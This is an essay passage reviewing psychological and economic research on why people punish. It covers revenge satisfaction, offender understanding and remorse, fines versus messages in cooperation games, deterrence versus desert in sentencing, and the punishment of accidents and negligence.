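The comparative suffering hypothesis comes from the Dutch psychologist Nico Frijda. It holds that an offence creates an emotional imbalance between victim and offender, and that the victim recovers when the offender has suffered about as much. *What gives victims satisfaction when they seek revenge?* (Gollwitzer, Meder and Schmitt, 2011) defines the hypothesis so that suffering caused by fate is enough. If your neighbour poisons your hedge and a storm then takes the neighbour's roof off, you should feel better. An older finding, that onlookers are less inclined to punish an offender who has already had a misfortune, gives this idea some support.

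According to the understanding hypothesis, revenge satisfies victims only if the offender also sees that it came because of what they did. A chance misfortune doesn't meet this condition unless the offender takes it as punishment for the wrong. Adam Smith held a similar view in the eighteenth century. *What makes revenge sweet?* (Jarrett, 2011) quotes a passage in which Smith writes that the main aim of revenge is frequently to give the offender a juster sense of the wrong they have done, and that revenge is imperfect without it.

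To separate the hypotheses, Gollwitzer and Denzler (2009), in *What makes revenge satisfactory*, varied whether the offender's loss came from the victim or from bad luck, and whether the offender showed any understanding of it. They used a word-recognition test instead of asking people how they felt. Participants decided as fast as they could whether a string of letters was a real word, which people do more quickly when the word relates to something already on their minds. Denzler and colleagues (2008), in *How goal fulfillment decreases aggression*, explain that people keep thoughts about a goal accessible until they have achieved it, and then suppress them to get on with other things. People whose revenge has achieved its goal should therefore become somewhat slower to recognise aggressive words.

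Aggressive thoughts became less accessible when participants had taken revenge and the offender signalled that they understood why. Revenge without this understanding left those thoughts as accessible as before, according to In-Mind's *On the dark and bright sides to vengeance*. The reaction-time test is useful because people can't easily adjust their speed to make themselves look better. But it measures whether a goal still occupies someone, which isn't the same as whether they are pleased.

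Gollwitzer and colleagues asked about satisfaction directly in three experiments, and the first gave mixed results. Eighty-three students each wrote a short essay and swapped it for marking with a partner in another room. The partner didn't exist, and every student received an unfairly harsh mark that affected their pay. The students then drew lots. Some lots let them take money from the partner, while others made the partner lose money by chance. Some students also got a message in which the partner said the loss was perhaps "the price I have to pay for being so mean to you".

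Students whose partner lost money by chance were just as satisfied as those who could take it themselves, as the comparative suffering hypothesis predicts. But among the students who took revenge, those who received the message tended to be more satisfied than those who didn't, as the understanding hypothesis predicts. Neither result is very secure, because the students were split into at least four groups of only about 20, and a comparison of two groups that size will miss a true difference of 0.6 standard deviations more than half the time.

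In the second experiment, nobody could take revenge. Instead, a lottery made the unfair partner either lose or gain course credits. Students whose partner lost credits were more satisfied than students whose partner gained them, but only if the partner who lost credits also sent a message saying the loss was deserved. This is evidence against comparative suffering, since the loss alone didn't make the victims more satisfied. It is also evidence against the view that the punishment itself has to carry the victim's message, because the partner drew the lesson from a lottery loss that the victim hadn't imposed.

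The third experiment gave the clearest support for the understanding hypothesis. Students solved anagrams with a partner to earn raffle tickets for a €25 voucher, and the partner claimed nearly all the tickets. About 60% of the students took full advantage of a chance to cut the partner's share. Most of those who then wrote to the partner mentioned the unfairness. One student apologised for taking the tickets but added that the partner had cared only about themselves. The researchers had prepared the partner's reply, which either accepted that the cut was a response to selfishness or complained about the cut.

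Students who took revenge were more satisfied than students who didn't, but only if the partner's reply showed understanding. Those who got an indignant reply were no more satisfied than students who did nothing. The students chose whether to take revenge, so those who took it may have been angrier or less forgiving from the start. The comparison between the two replies doesn't have that problem, but an indignant reply is a fresh annoyance, so some of the difference could come from students disliking the complaint rather than valuing the understanding.

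### Understanding or remorse

A partner who says they suffered a loss because they had been mean has connected the loss with their conduct and conceded that the conduct was bad. People can see the connection without conceding that they behaved badly. A driver may know that a passer-by let down their tyres because the car was blocking a wheelchair ramp, and still blame the passer-by rather than accept that it was wrong to park there.

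Funk, McGeer and Gollwitzer (2014), in *Get the Message*, separated the two in three studies. Princeton University's *Victims want to change, not just punish, offenders* (2014) describes one of them. Princeton undergraduates had two minutes to solve as many anagrams as they could, earning 10 cents for each. Each student had a partner, really a computer program, that did the same task and always solved one fewer. Both then proposed how to split the combined earnings, and the final division was the average of the two proposals. Students generally proposed a nearly even split, while the program claimed everything. If the student solved ten anagrams and the program nine, the student would get less than 50 cents of the $1.90 they had earned together, and the program more than $1.40.

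Most of the students then had the chance to reduce the partner's earnings. Those who did so received one of three responses:

- no reply;
- a reply that acknowledged the cut and admitted to greed, but saw nothing wrong with it, because the partner always tried to get as much as possible;
- a reply that acknowledged the cut, admitted to greed and said that the partner now saw what was wrong with it and shouldn't behave like that.

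Only the repentant reply made punishing satisfying. Students who got the unrepentant reply or no reply were as dissatisfied as students who never had the chance to punish. The repentant reply was also the only one after which students agreed that everybody had got what they deserved.

The understanding effect in the earlier experiments may therefore have been partly an effect of remorse. But the unrepentant reply in this study does more than show understanding, since the partner also defends the greed and more or less promises to repeat it. A victim might be glad that the offender has understood and equally annoyed by the defiance, so that the two feelings cancel out. Students did not rate the unrepentant reply below silence, which fits either this explanation or indifference. To find out whether understanding has any value on its own, researchers would need a reply in which the partner says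 only that they lost money for being greedy.

To explain the 2008 results, Funk and colleagues also suggested that people who predicted revenge would feel good may have been imagining a chastened offender. The free rider in the 2008 game never responded to the punishment, and in the anagram game, punishing a silent offender was no more satisfying than being unable to punish. When Funk and colleagues let participants know whether the offender would acknowledge the punishment, they accurately predicted how revenge would feel.

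That explains the bad predictions better than the bad mood. Carlsmith and colleagues' punishers felt *worse* than people who couldn't punish, whereas students with a silent partner were only as dissatisfied as those who couldn't. This may be because the 2008 study asked people how they felt, while the later one asked how satisfied they were that justice had been served, and people can be satisfied of that while in a bad mood. Carlsmith also suspected that uncertainty prolongs emotions. Punishers who get no reply have paid to send a message without knowing whether it was understood, so they might well still be thinking about it ten minutes later.

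### Remorse or power

A victim could enjoy an apology mainly because the offender, by apologising, gives up some of the power they showed in wronging the victim. Kłusek describes a family of philosophical theories in which the whole purpose of punishment is to correct this imbalance. On these theories, a crime expresses the insulting claim that the offender matters and the victim doesn't, and punishment lowers the offender and raises the victim until they are equal again. If victims want this, a repentant reply satisfies them because it makes them feel powerful, and the offender's change of heart is incidental.

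*Victims need more than power* (Fischer, Twardawski and colleagues, 2022) reports six studies with a total of 2,134 participants. In four of them, people read about an unfair situation and imagined taking revenge. The researchers then independently varied whether the offender said that they respected the victim and considered them competent, and whether the offender said that they understood their behaviour was wrong and wouldn't repeat it. Each message made people more satisfied and more willing to reconcile, but the message of moral change had the stronger effect, according to Fischer and colleagues' summary for SPSP, a society of social psychologists.

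In the other two studies, people recalled a time when they had taken revenge on someone who treated them unfairly. Those who had felt stronger and more respected afterwards were more satisfied, and so were those who thought the offender had changed morally. Only the perceived moral change was associated with willingness to reconcile. These results are correlational, and the influence could run the other way, since people who have already reconciled with the offender have reason to remember that person as reformed.

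These results make it hard to maintain that victims like remorse only because it gives them power, but they don't rule out a more practical motive. The message of moral change included a promise not to do it again, which would also please a victim who cared only about deterrence. An offender might instead say, as people who are always late often do, "I see that it was wrong, but I'll probably do it again." That would satisfy a victim who wanted moral agreement more than it would satisfy one who wanted safety.

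Wanting revenge may be compatible with wanting to mend a relationship. Across three studies with 860 participants, *The Pleasure of Revenge Predicts Both Vengeful and Benevolent Motivations* (Dyduch-Hazar, Mrozinski and Golec de Zavala, 2024) found that people who took more pleasure in revenge had both stronger vengeful motives and stronger benevolent motives towards the person who provoked them.

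### What the punishment adds

In the 2014 anagram game, the only offenders who repented were ones the student had punished, so it was impossible to tell whether students were satisfied because their punishment had worked or simply because the offender was sorry. *Not revenge, but change is sweet* (Hechler, Funk and Kessler, 2023) separated these explanations by including offenders who changed without being punished and offenders who were punished but didn't change.

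In all three studies, with 824 participants in total, victims were more satisfied that justice had been served when the offender changed, and this effect was the same size whether or not the offender was punished. In the second study, punishment itself made victims feel more powerful, but this result did not replicate in the third. The third study also compared victims who chose the punishment themselves with victims for whom the researchers chose it.

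If victims are just as pleased when an offender comes to regret the act unprompted, their satisfaction seems to come from the regret, and the punishment looks unnecessary. This is the most serious difficulty for using satisfaction as evidence that punishment is a message. But victims would be just as pleased if punishment were a means of obtaining regret. Someone who takes taxis to the station is equally pleased to arrive when a friend drives them, yet the purpose of the taxi is still to get them there. Hechler and colleagues' results count against the ideas that victims value punishment in itself and that they need to get the message across themselves. The results leave open whether people punish because they hope the offender will change.

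Suffering may also matter more than Gollwitzer's experiments suggest. In *A Painful Message*, Aharoni, Simpson and colleagues (2022) gave 514 American adults summaries of criminal cases in which the defendant had spent ten weeks in jail awaiting trial. Some defendants had suffered in that time from anxiety, the loss of a job and a worsening illness such as asthma. Some deeply regretted the crime, according to a jail therapist. Participants were then told that the defendant would get immediate parole and rated their satisfaction with that as the whole sentence. Kłusek reports that suffering raised satisfaction, just as understanding did, and that both effects were strongest for the less serious crimes.

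Before collecting data, Aharoni and colleagues filed a plan (a preregistration) predicting that people would be most satisfied when the defendant both suffered and understood. On sentencing, at least, the combination had no more effect than either one alone. So suffering seems to matter even without understanding. But the participants were onlookers reading about strangers, and a burglary victim may care less than they did about the burglar's asthma.

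People retaliating on their own behalf provide similar evidence. In Gollwitzer's earlier experiments, the avengers read a note from the offender and never saw the offender suffer. In *What stops revenge taking?*, Eder, Mitschke and Gollwitzer showed participants how an opponent reacted to a punishment and measured how severely they punished the opponent before and after. Seeing the opponent in pain reduced later punishment the most. Punishment did not fall when the opponent reacted with sadness or only said they were suffering. The drop after seeing pain could mean that participants felt they had got even, or that they felt sorry for someone they had hurt.

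### Satisfaction and motives

Even a perfect measure of satisfaction wouldn't reliably show why people punish. A diner who complains about a cold meal and gets a free dessert will be happier than one who gets only an apology, but the diner didn't complain to get a dessert. Similarly, almost anyone would rather hear "I was wrong" than "I'd do it again", whatever they were hoping for when they cut the offender's pay. In-Mind also cites a paper by Gollwitzer and Brad Bushman in which people punished a wrongdoer whether or not they expected it to improve their mood. People who punish for the sake of justice may find it satisfying without that being their reason for doing it.

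Molnar and colleagues offered participants paid choices between severity and explanation, and those choices are stronger evidence of motive than ratings made after a pleasant surprise. The ratings are better evidence of what kind of message would count as a success. Participants could pay to inform an offender but never heard back, so their choices can't show whether they also wanted the offender to agree.

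The offences were minor in nearly all of this research, and the researchers either staged them or asked people to imagine them. To study real grievances, Molnar and colleagues also collected nearly 100 revenge stories from Quora, a question-and-answer website. Chicago Booth reports that the best predictor of a story's views and upvotes was whether the offender learned the reason for the punishment, over and above whether the offender suffered.

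Views and upvotes come from readers, however, so they may not reflect what satisfied the people who took revenge. A story is better when the villain realises who did it and why, and readers might upvote it for that reason. Popular stories also attract more readers because they are popular, and people who post their revenge online are probably prouder of it than most people who take revenge. Still, readers with no stake in the dispute and no experimenter to please prefer revenge in which the offender learns the reason for it.

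Evidence from victims of crime is thinner. *The Psychosocial and Contextual Predictors of Revenge Desire and Attitudes*, a review of research on crime victims, found three studies that compared the severity of the offender's legal punishment with the victim's feelings of revenge. In two of them, victims felt less vengeful when the punishment was harsher, but in one of these the link disappeared after accounting for symptoms of post-traumatic stress. The third study, which questioned victims several years after the trial, found no link and suggests that a harsh sentence may bring relief that doesn't last. These findings don't show whether the offenders understood or regretted what they had done, which the laboratory work suggests matters most.

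Outside the laboratory, victims may find it hard to get the reply that satisfies them. APS Observer describes a study in which people recalled a time they took revenge and a time someone took revenge on them. They thought their own revenge had restored fairness but that the revenge against them was excessive. Someone who feels unfairly treated is unlikely to reply that they now see what they did wrong. Some victims don't expect punishment to lead to that conversation at all. *Talking punishment* (2023) reports interviews with 40 victims of crime about punishment and about communicating with the offender. Some thought one could replace the other, while others wanted each for separate reasons.

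## How severe a penalty people choose and whether a message can replace it

In the slider experiment, some people accepted a milder penalty so that the offender would learn the reason for it. They still took 50 cents from the offender, because they could not send the explanation without a fine. People who punish only to send a message should prefer to explain without a fine, or, if they can't, to impose the smallest penalty that makes the message clear. Those who think the offender deserves to lose something should want the fine as well, and a larger one for a worse offence.

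### Penalties that cost nothing

Most people don't seem to believe the incentive account's claim that a penalty must take something from the offender to have an effect. In the first of four experiments by Sarin and colleagues, people expected harmless punishments that communicated something to be as effective as harmful ones. *Punishment* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2020), a conference summary of the same experiments, calls the harmless penalties "costless". That may be the better word, since a telling-off in front of your friends takes no money from you but can still hurt.

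People who expect a costless penalty to work might only be treating it as a threat. For example, an employee who gets a formal written warning loses nothing that day but may lose the job next time. The fourth experiment makes it less likely that this is the full explanation, because people expected learning to depend on how easily the offender could infer what the punisher meant to communicate. But a clear threat should also work better than an obscure one, since the offender has to know which act it applies to. The third experiment found that people readily look for the message in a punishment and work out what it is.

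In the second experiment, people systematically preferred harmless punishments to the usual harmful ones in some situations. One reason to prefer a mild penalty is doubt about whether the offender did anything wrong. Szanton, Martin and colleagues (2024) point out that a heavy penalty for an ambiguous offence can look disproportionate, and that people regard unfairness as a wrong in itself. If a new colleague drinks milk from the office fridge that may or may not have been for everyone, a fine could put the punisher in the wrong. With a remark, the punisher can let the colleague know whose milk it was without harming them if they had good reason to think it was shared.

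All four findings are mainly about what people expect punishment to do and how they interpret it. They don't show that harmless penalties change an offender's conduct, and people can be wrong about discipline. For example, a parent may be sure that a stern look is enough to stop a child from taking biscuits, but the child takes more the next day.

### Whether disapproval changes behaviour

Economists have tested this in public goods games, the shared-pot games that Carlsmith, Wilson and Gilbert used to study revenge. In 2003 David Masclet and colleagues let players send each other points that signalled disapproval but took no money. Later researchers tried an unhappy face, which also affected cooperation. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* (2024) accepts earlier findings that people cooperate more when they expect negative feedback,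 even if it takes no money from them, but questions whether the effect lasts. People might learn to ignore disapproval that isn't clearly connected to anything they gain or lose.

Most earlier games were too short to show this, so the 2024 experiment ran for 40 rounds. Some players could send numerical disapproval messages, some could pay to reduce others' earnings, and some could do neither. Disapproval sustained cooperation less well than fines did. The judgment people made in the first experiment by Sarin and colleagues may therefore hold for a first reprimand but not after many.

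This gives some practical support to philosophers who think a message must come with a burden. *What's Really Wrong with Fining Crimes?* quotes John Kleinig's view that "hard treatment may register where words fail". The burden may help by showing that the punisher is serious. If so, the incentive and the message are hard to separate, because the fine is part of why the offender believes the words.

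Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues (2013), in *Punish and Voice*, tested fines and messages separately and together. Each version of their game had twelve groups of four players, who stayed together for 30 rounds and could contribute up to 20 units per round. In the middle ten rounds, players in some groups could fine one another, paying 1 unit to take 3 from another player. Players in other groups could send a message saying how much people should contribute and giving one of three reasons: everyone would be better off, it was the right thing to do, or there would be consequences for those who didn't. Players in a third set of groups could do both. The table shows the average contributions.

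| Rounds | Fines only | Messages only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10, before either was available | 6.25 | 8.33 | 8.23 |
| 16–20, while available | 10.65 | 9.90 | 14.46 |
| 21–30, after the option ended | 3.75 | 5.05 | 9.08 |

There was no significant difference between messages alone and messages with fines in rounds 11 to 15, but messages alone fell behind in rounds 16 to 20. Andrighetto and colleagues explain that players stopped treating the stated norm as important after they saw others ignore it without consequences. The 40-round game was designed to detect much the same decline.

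Contributions rose by 4.4 units between the first ten rounds and rounds 16 to 20 in groups with fines, by 1.6 in groups with messages, and by 6.2 in groups with both. The first two gains add up to 6.0, so fines and messages could have raised contributions independently. The contributions alone therefore don't establish Andrighetto and colleagues' argument that fines and norms work better together because they interact.

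The groups with both options seldom needed to fine anyone, which is better evidence for an interaction. Players who had only fines sent an average of 1.24 punishment points each, compared with 0.16 for players who could also send messages. As a result, net earnings in rounds 11 to 20 were 31% higher in the groups with both. From a fine alone, you can learn that somebody is annoyed but not how much you should have contributed, so players with only fines had to find that out by trial and error.

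Other games have given less encouraging results. Andrighetto and colleagues describe a study by Noussair and Tucker in which disapproval points and fines together raised cooperation more than either alone, but the fines reduced the groups' earnings. Andrighetto and colleagues suggest that stating an amount and giving a reason conveys a norm more directly than a bad rating does. They also cite work by Janssen and co-authors in which players could talk at length, and cooperation lasted longer after communication alone than after communication with punishment. Communication may work without fines when people can make real agreements with each other.

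Words also affect how people react to being fined. *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners* studied games in which players could punish those who had punished them. This option reduced contributions and efficiency only when the players couldn't communicate. The paper suggests that once a group has stated its norm, players see a fine as enforcing it rather than as a personal attack.

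In these games, players with more options could also impose penalties of different severity. Two experiments come closer to holding severity constant while changing what a penalty seems to mean. Rizzolli and Tremewan (2018) gave people a chance to steal and punished those convicted with either a tedious task or a fine. To make the two penalties comparable, they based each fine on what people would pay to avoid the task. Stealing fell most when the tedious task was combined with a severe conviction procedure. Rizzolli and Tremewan think people may see a fine as a less clear condemnation of the act, perhaps because it looks like a price. The procedure affects the chance of conviction as well as the message, so its effect is harder to interpret than the effect of using a task instead of a fine.

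Nosenzo, Xiao and Xue (2022) compared punishment that could benefit the punisher with punishment that could benefit a third party, keeping the outcomes identical for the person facing punishment. Self-serving punishment was less effective and more likely to backfire, and it reduced the social stigma of selfishness. Someone who only wanted to maximise their own payoff would have no reason to care who benefits, so the incentive account can't easily explain this difference in behaviour. The study doesn't show that a penalty that cost the punished person nothing would have worked just as well.

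### Whether punishers will settle for words

Even if words worked as well as a fine, the punisher might not be content with them. Xiao and Houser tested this in 2005 with an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection leaves both players with nothing, so the second player has to give up money to punish an unfair offer. People rejected unfair offers less often when they could send the proposer a written message about how they felt.

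That finding has two weaknesses. A player who rejects an offer is also refusing to cooperate, so fewer rejections might not mean less punishment. And writing the message might have calmed people down, regardless of who would read it. Dickinson and Masclet found support for that idea in a public goods game, where people punished less after writing messages they knew nobody would receive.

Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues (2023), in *Communicating emotions, but not expressing them privately, reduces moral punishment*, addressed both problems with a prisoner's dilemma. Each player chose whether to invest 30 cents in a joint venture. If both invested, each gained 10 cents. If only one did, the investor lost 10 cents and the other player gained 20. The participant could then pay a few cents to take ten times as much from the partner. The partners were computer programs with photographs of real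 faces, and half of them refused to invest.

In the first experiment, 203 people played 20 rounds. After each round, about half of them rated how happy and how agitated they felt before deciding whether to punish, and they believed their partner would see the ratings. Compared with the other participants, they did less of what Philippsen and colleagues call moral punishment, which is punishing a partner who took advantage of your cooperation.

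Moral punishment here is an estimate from a statistical model, not the share of cheats who were punished. The model assumes that an exploited player punishes because of the exploitation with probability *p*. Otherwise, the player may still punish out of a general tendency to punish anybody, with probability *b*. The total chance of punishment is *p* + (1 − *p*)*b*. Suppose that messages lower *p* from 0.50 to 0.45 but raise *b* from 0.10 to 0.20. Moral punishment (*p*) falls, yet the cheat's chance of being fined rises from 0.55 to 0.56. The figures are invented, but the first experiment did find a rise in *b* that only just missed significance, so players who could send messages may not have fined cheats much less often.

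In the second experiment, which had 1,681 participants, *b* did not rise significantly among people who sent messages. One group chose an emoji to send to the partner, another chose an emoji that the computer saved without sending, and the rest did neither. Sending an emoji reduced moral punishment compared with both other groups, while saving one made no detectable difference. So the reduction seems to depend on communicating with the offender rather than on expressing a feeling privately.

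The reduction was very small, though, with an effect size (*w*) of 0.04 in the first experiment and 0.01 in the second, where 0.1 counts as small. Philippsen and colleagues conclude that communicating emotions doesn't come close to replacing punishment. They think a wish to correct the unfair difference in payoffs is probably much more important. An exploited player ended the round 30 cents behind the partner. Sending an angry emoji left that gap unchanged, but in the second experiment the player could spend 3 cents to cut the partner's payoff by 30 and finish only 3 cents behind.

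However, their experiments may understate how much people value a message. Players could both send an angry emoji and fine their partner, so they didn't have to choose, and skipping the fine would have saved them almost nothing. With an emoji, they could show a feeling but not give a reason or ask for a change. Many players may also have had little to express, since after being matched with a partner who refused to invest, players chose the neutral face most often (25% of the time, compared with 20% for the angry one). In the slider experiment, where people had to give something up to send a real explanation, the message mattered more.

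Asking people to think about their feelings also had drawbacks. Those who recorded an emoji privately cooperated less and became more likely to punish partners, whatever the partners had done. Both emoji groups more often punished partners for refusing to invest when they themselves had also refused. An organisation that asks people to record how they feel about a colleague's conduct, and then does nothing with the answers, may see more punishment and less cooperation.

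### Severity and the gravity of the offence

The largest body of evidence on severity comes from studies that ask people to sentence imaginary criminals. These studies compared retribution with deterrence, and researchers asked only later what the results imply about messages.

Deterrence and retribution require different sentences when crimes are hard to detect. Suppose a fraud brings in $1,000. If the authorities catch half of all frauds, a fine has to exceed $2,000 to make the average fraud unprofitable. If they catch one in ten, it has to exceed $10,000. Someone who cares only about what the offender deserves would set the same fine in both cases, because the offender did the same thing. But they would reduce it for a fraudster who had a good reason.

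*Why Do We Punish?* (Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson, 2002) varied these features in three studies of Princeton students. In the first, some of the 336 participants read about a man who embezzled from his employer, and others about a man who illegally dumped toxic waste for profit. In one version, both crimes were embezzlement, but one man spent the money on gambling and a lavish life while the other sent it to the company's underpaid factory workers overseas. The researchers also told people that the crime was easy or hard to detect, or that the case would get little or a lot of publicity.

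On a seven-point scale of severity, people gave the less blameworthy offenders an average of 4.1, or several months in jail, and the more blameworthy ones 5.4, or a little over a year. Detection and publicity made no difference. Even when only the motive for the crime changed, the average rose from 3.7 to 4.5.

In the second study, 329 students read about a case that combined both sorts of blame, and the gap grew. The embezzler with a good cause got three to four weeks, and the polluter who acted for profit got a year. The students correctly answered questions about how hard each crime was to detect, but they didn't use that information when choosing a sentence.

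Ninety-six of them then chose sentences twice more, once after a description of deterrence and once after one of just deserts. Their average on the severity scale, initially 3.8, hardly changed when they thought about desert (3.7) but rose to 4.8 when they thought about deterrence. The increase was the same whether the crime was easy or hard to detect, even though the instructions explained that crimes that are harder to detect need heavier penalties. Most of these students seem to have taken deterrence to mean punishing everyone more harshly.

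People nevertheless say they want to deter crime. In the third study, 351 students rated how much a company should spend on preventing future embezzlement and on catching the culprit. On a scale where 4 meant a normal amount, they gave prevention 5.5 on average and catching the culprit 4.2. Yet when they sentenced the culprit, only the motive for the crime mattered. *On Justifying Punishment* (Carlsmith, 2008) found the same inconsistency in two nationally representative samples, so it isn't peculiar to Princeton students. People supported laws based on deterrence in the abstract but rejected the consequences of those laws.

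The offender's risk of reoffending doesn't explain the sentences either. *Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment* (2000) found that people increased the punishment for more serious offences but not for offenders who were more likely to commit similar ones later.

A defender of deterrence might say that serious crimes call for heavier sentences because they are more important to prevent. Carlsmith and colleagues reply that this can't explain why the generous embezzler gets less time than the gambler for the same crime. Their publicity test is less convincing. They assume that someone who wants to deter would give a heavier sentence in a widely reported case, to make an example of the offender. But a sentence that more people hear about may deter enough of them without being heavier. The detection test doesn't have this problem.

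Another possibility, which Carlsmith and colleagues suggest themselves, is that people think about deterrence when they write a law and about fairness when they sentence a person. Someone who favours heavier penalties for frauds that are hard to detect may still think it unfair to give a particular fraudster an extra year because others are not caught.

### Desert or emphasis

On Duff's view, a heavier punishment conveys stronger censure. A school that gives 10 minutes' detention for lateness, 30 for cheating and 60 for bullying is telling pupils which offence it considers worst. Someone who punishes to express censure would also give the polluter a longer sentence than the generous embezzler, and would ignore detection rates, because a fraud is no more wrong for being hard to detect. They wouldn't need to increase the penalty for a publicised case either, since a larger audience can hear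 the same message.

So the findings of Carlsmith and colleagues fit retribution and this view equally well. The three researchers themselves explain just deserts by describing punishment as a way of censuring or blaming the offender, and say that this is why the penalty has to match the degree of blame. Their studies do rule out that ordinary people sentence offenders by calculating what would deter others.

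The two explanations predict different reactions to a change of scale. Suppose the school halves all its detentions, to 5, 15 and 30 minutes, and every pupil knows about it. The order is the same, so a teacher who wants only to communicate blame can do so as well as before. A teacher who thinks that a cheat deserves half an hour of lost freedom will be unhappy with 15 minutes, even if it clearly marks cheating as worse than lateness.

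Researchers could use prison conditions in a similar way. Carlsmith and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that people who learned a prison was comfortable would lengthen the sentences served there. People might do this because they think the offenders would suffer too little, or because they think everyone would take a year there as mild criticism. To separate these motives, an experimenter could tell participants that the prison is comfortable but that the public believes it is harsh. Participants who want the offender to suffer in proportion to the crime should still add time, while those who want to show the public how bad the crime was would have no need to. The test works less well for messages to the offender, who will soon discover what the prison is like.

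A third test would let participants express blame separately from the sentence. Before choosing a sentence, they might rate the wrong from 1 to 10, and a judge would formally read the rating out to the offender in court. If sentences differ because people use them to express how much they blame each offender, the rating should partly replace the sentence as a way to do that, and the gap between three weeks and a year should shrink. If people are matching suffering to the crime, the gap should stay the same. The emoji experiments gave participants a similar option on a small scale, and punishment fell only slightly. But an emoji is a poor substitute for a formal statement of how wrong an act was, and those experiments didn't compare offences of different gravity.

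In the Zurich trust game, people took more from worse offenders even when punishing in secret, and the effect was roughly three-quarters as large as in the open. They would have had no reason to do so if severity served only to tell the offender how wrong the act was. This is some evidence that people punish worse offenders more severely mainly because they think those offenders deserve it, at least when the offence is keeping a few francs, and that communication or deterrence makes the difference larger. Habit may also play a part.

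### Accidents

Neither explanation easily accounts for how people punish accidents. Cushman (2008) compares two drivers with the same state of mind, one of whom hits a tree while the other kills a girl. A $250 ticket seems far too light for the driver who killed the girl, even though years in prison would seem far too harsh for the one who hit the tree. Cushman found that people judge how wrong an act was mainly by what the person intended or believed, but give more weight to the harm it caused when they judge how much punishment it deserves.

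If a sentence expressed only how wrong the act was, the two drivers should get the same sentence. It could instead express how much harm was done or how much the victim mattered, but then the message isn't only about the offender's conduct, and the driver who hit the tree might well conclude that the conduct was acceptable.

*Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a "Trembling Hand" Game* (Cushman, Dreber and colleagues, 2009) used a game with real money to separate what people intended from what happened. One player divided $10 by choosing one of three weighted dice. One die usually gave that player everything, one usually split the money equally, and one usually gave everything to the other player. A player could therefore choose the equal-split die and still, by chance, end up with all the money. The second player could then add up to $9 to the first player's earnings or take up to $9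 away, at no cost to themselves. Thirty people took the second role, and each responded to all nine combinations of die and result.

On average, choosing the selfish die instead of the fair one made the second player's response $1.47 worse. A stingy result made it $4.29 worse, whichever die had produced it. Sixteen of the 30 ignored the choice of die. When explaining their guess about the first player's choice, 28 people referred to what each die was likely to produce, so the 16 hadn't misunderstood the game.

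Part of that response was a wish to even up the money. In another version of the game, the first player had no choice of die and so no control over the result, and a stingy result still made the response $2.17 worse. That is about half of the $4.29, and the other $2.12 appeared only when the first player had some control. When the first player could choose the division directly, a stingy choice made the response $5.77 worse, almost exactly the sum of the effects of intention, inequality and control.

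Cushman, Dreber and colleagues suggest that people react to control because they are inclined to teach a lesson. Punishing somebody for a result they couldn't have influenced is pointless. But someone who chose the fair die could have chosen the generous one, and a fine might lead them to take less risk with other people's money next time. Punishing results also protects you from people who cause harm deliberately and claim it was an accident. Neither reason applied in the game, which was anonymous and played only once. The researchers suppose people learned or inherited the habit in places where they met the same people repeatedly.

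That is a conjecture about why the habit exists, and the experiment didn't test whether anyone wanted to teach anything. A person with no interest in changing future behavior might also think it unfair to blame someone for a result they couldn't control. The lesson also wouldn't have been very clear, since a player who chose the fair die and then lost $4 might have concluded that fairness isn't good enough, or that the other player was a sore loser.

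*To Punish or to Leave* adapted the dice game so that some players could punish or reward their partner and others could keep the partner or switch to a new one. Someone's choice of die is a much better guide to their later behavior than the result of the roll, so the researchers predicted that people would consider only intentions when choosing a partner, but both intentions and results when punishing. They concluded that the two decisions depend on distinct cognitive processes. So when people punish an accident, it doesn't seem to be merely because the accident lowered their opinion of whoever caused it.

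### Negligence

The lesson is easier to identify with negligence. A parent who leaves a garden gate open with a toddler outside didn't intend any harm and may not have thought about the gate. It isn't obvious what punishment could achieve, since nobody weighs a penalty when they forget something. If people punish negligence only because of the harm it causes, they shouldn't mind the open gate when the toddler stays on the lawn.

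Sarin and Cushman's *Why do we punish negligent behaviors?* found in one study that people punished negligent agents whether or not any harm followed. In another, people punished a negligent person who caused no harm more than a careful person who did. This conflicts with the dice game, where the result mattered more than the choice. The findings may differ because a careful person has already done what a lesson would teach, while a player who chose the fair die could have chosen a safer one.

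Sarin and Cushman argue that people punish negligence to change how someone thinks and behaves in future. Punishing someone for forgetting can help them remember, because things that had important consequences come to mind more easily. The parent who got a furious lecture about the gate will probably remember the gate the next time they carry out the washing. On this view, the penalty fits what the offender needs to learn, so the toddler's good luck is no reason to let the parent off.

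This kind of learning needn't involve communication in Grice's sense. A parent who trapped a finger in the gate might also remember it, though nobody would have meant anything by it. The lecture makes clear what the parent should remember, while a harsher penalty might make the memory stronger. Punishing negligence could therefore make sense on the incentive account too, as long as incentives can affect what people notice as well as what they choose.

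Retribution can also explain this, because people may think that a negligent person deserves punishment for not taking enough care. The parent could have fitted a spring to the gate last summer and didn't bother. That view explains why people punish negligence that causes no harm, and why they are more lenient towards careful people who have bad luck. *Varieties of Negligence* (2026) finds that people distinguish between kinds of negligence, and that their judgements depend partly on whether the person lacked diligence. A parent who fitted the spring, put a note on the door and still forgot needs help remembering at least as much as one who never tried. If people punish the parent who never tried much more, they are probably responding to the lack of effort and not only to what each parent still has to learn.

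## What offenders and onlookers infer from a punishment

Punishers may want the offender to understand them, and may expect even a harmless penalty to teach, but offenders and onlookers may draw other conclusions, including some about the punisher. Suppose a teenager comes home at two in the morning and the parents take away their phone for a week. The parents hope the teenager will see that staying out so late was wrong, but the teenager may decide that the parents are controlling. A younger brother who overhears may decide that staying out until two is a serious matter, or that his parents have always been hardest on the eldest.

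### Working backwards from a penalty

*What people learn from punishment* (Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2025) explains these differences with inverse planning, which means inferring a person's beliefs and motives by asking which ones would have produced their choice. If a colleague walks past the nearest café every morning to queue at another, you might infer that they prefer the coffee there or that they are avoiding someone. Your inference depends on what you already know about the coffee and the colleague.

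To reason this way about a penalty, an observer needs some idea of how authorities choose penalties. Radkani and colleagues propose that observers imagine an authority who gives each possible response *p*, including doing nothing, a score:

*U*(*p*) = *s* × *S*(*p*) + *b* × *O*(*p*) + *j* × *J*(*p*)

*S*(*p*) is what the authority gains or loses by responding in that way. *O*(*p*) is the effect on the offender, which is zero if the authority does nothing and more negative for harsher penalties. *J*(*p*) measures proportionality, which is highest when the penalty fits the act and falls as the penalty becomes too lenient or too harsh. The full equation also has constants that scale the terms.

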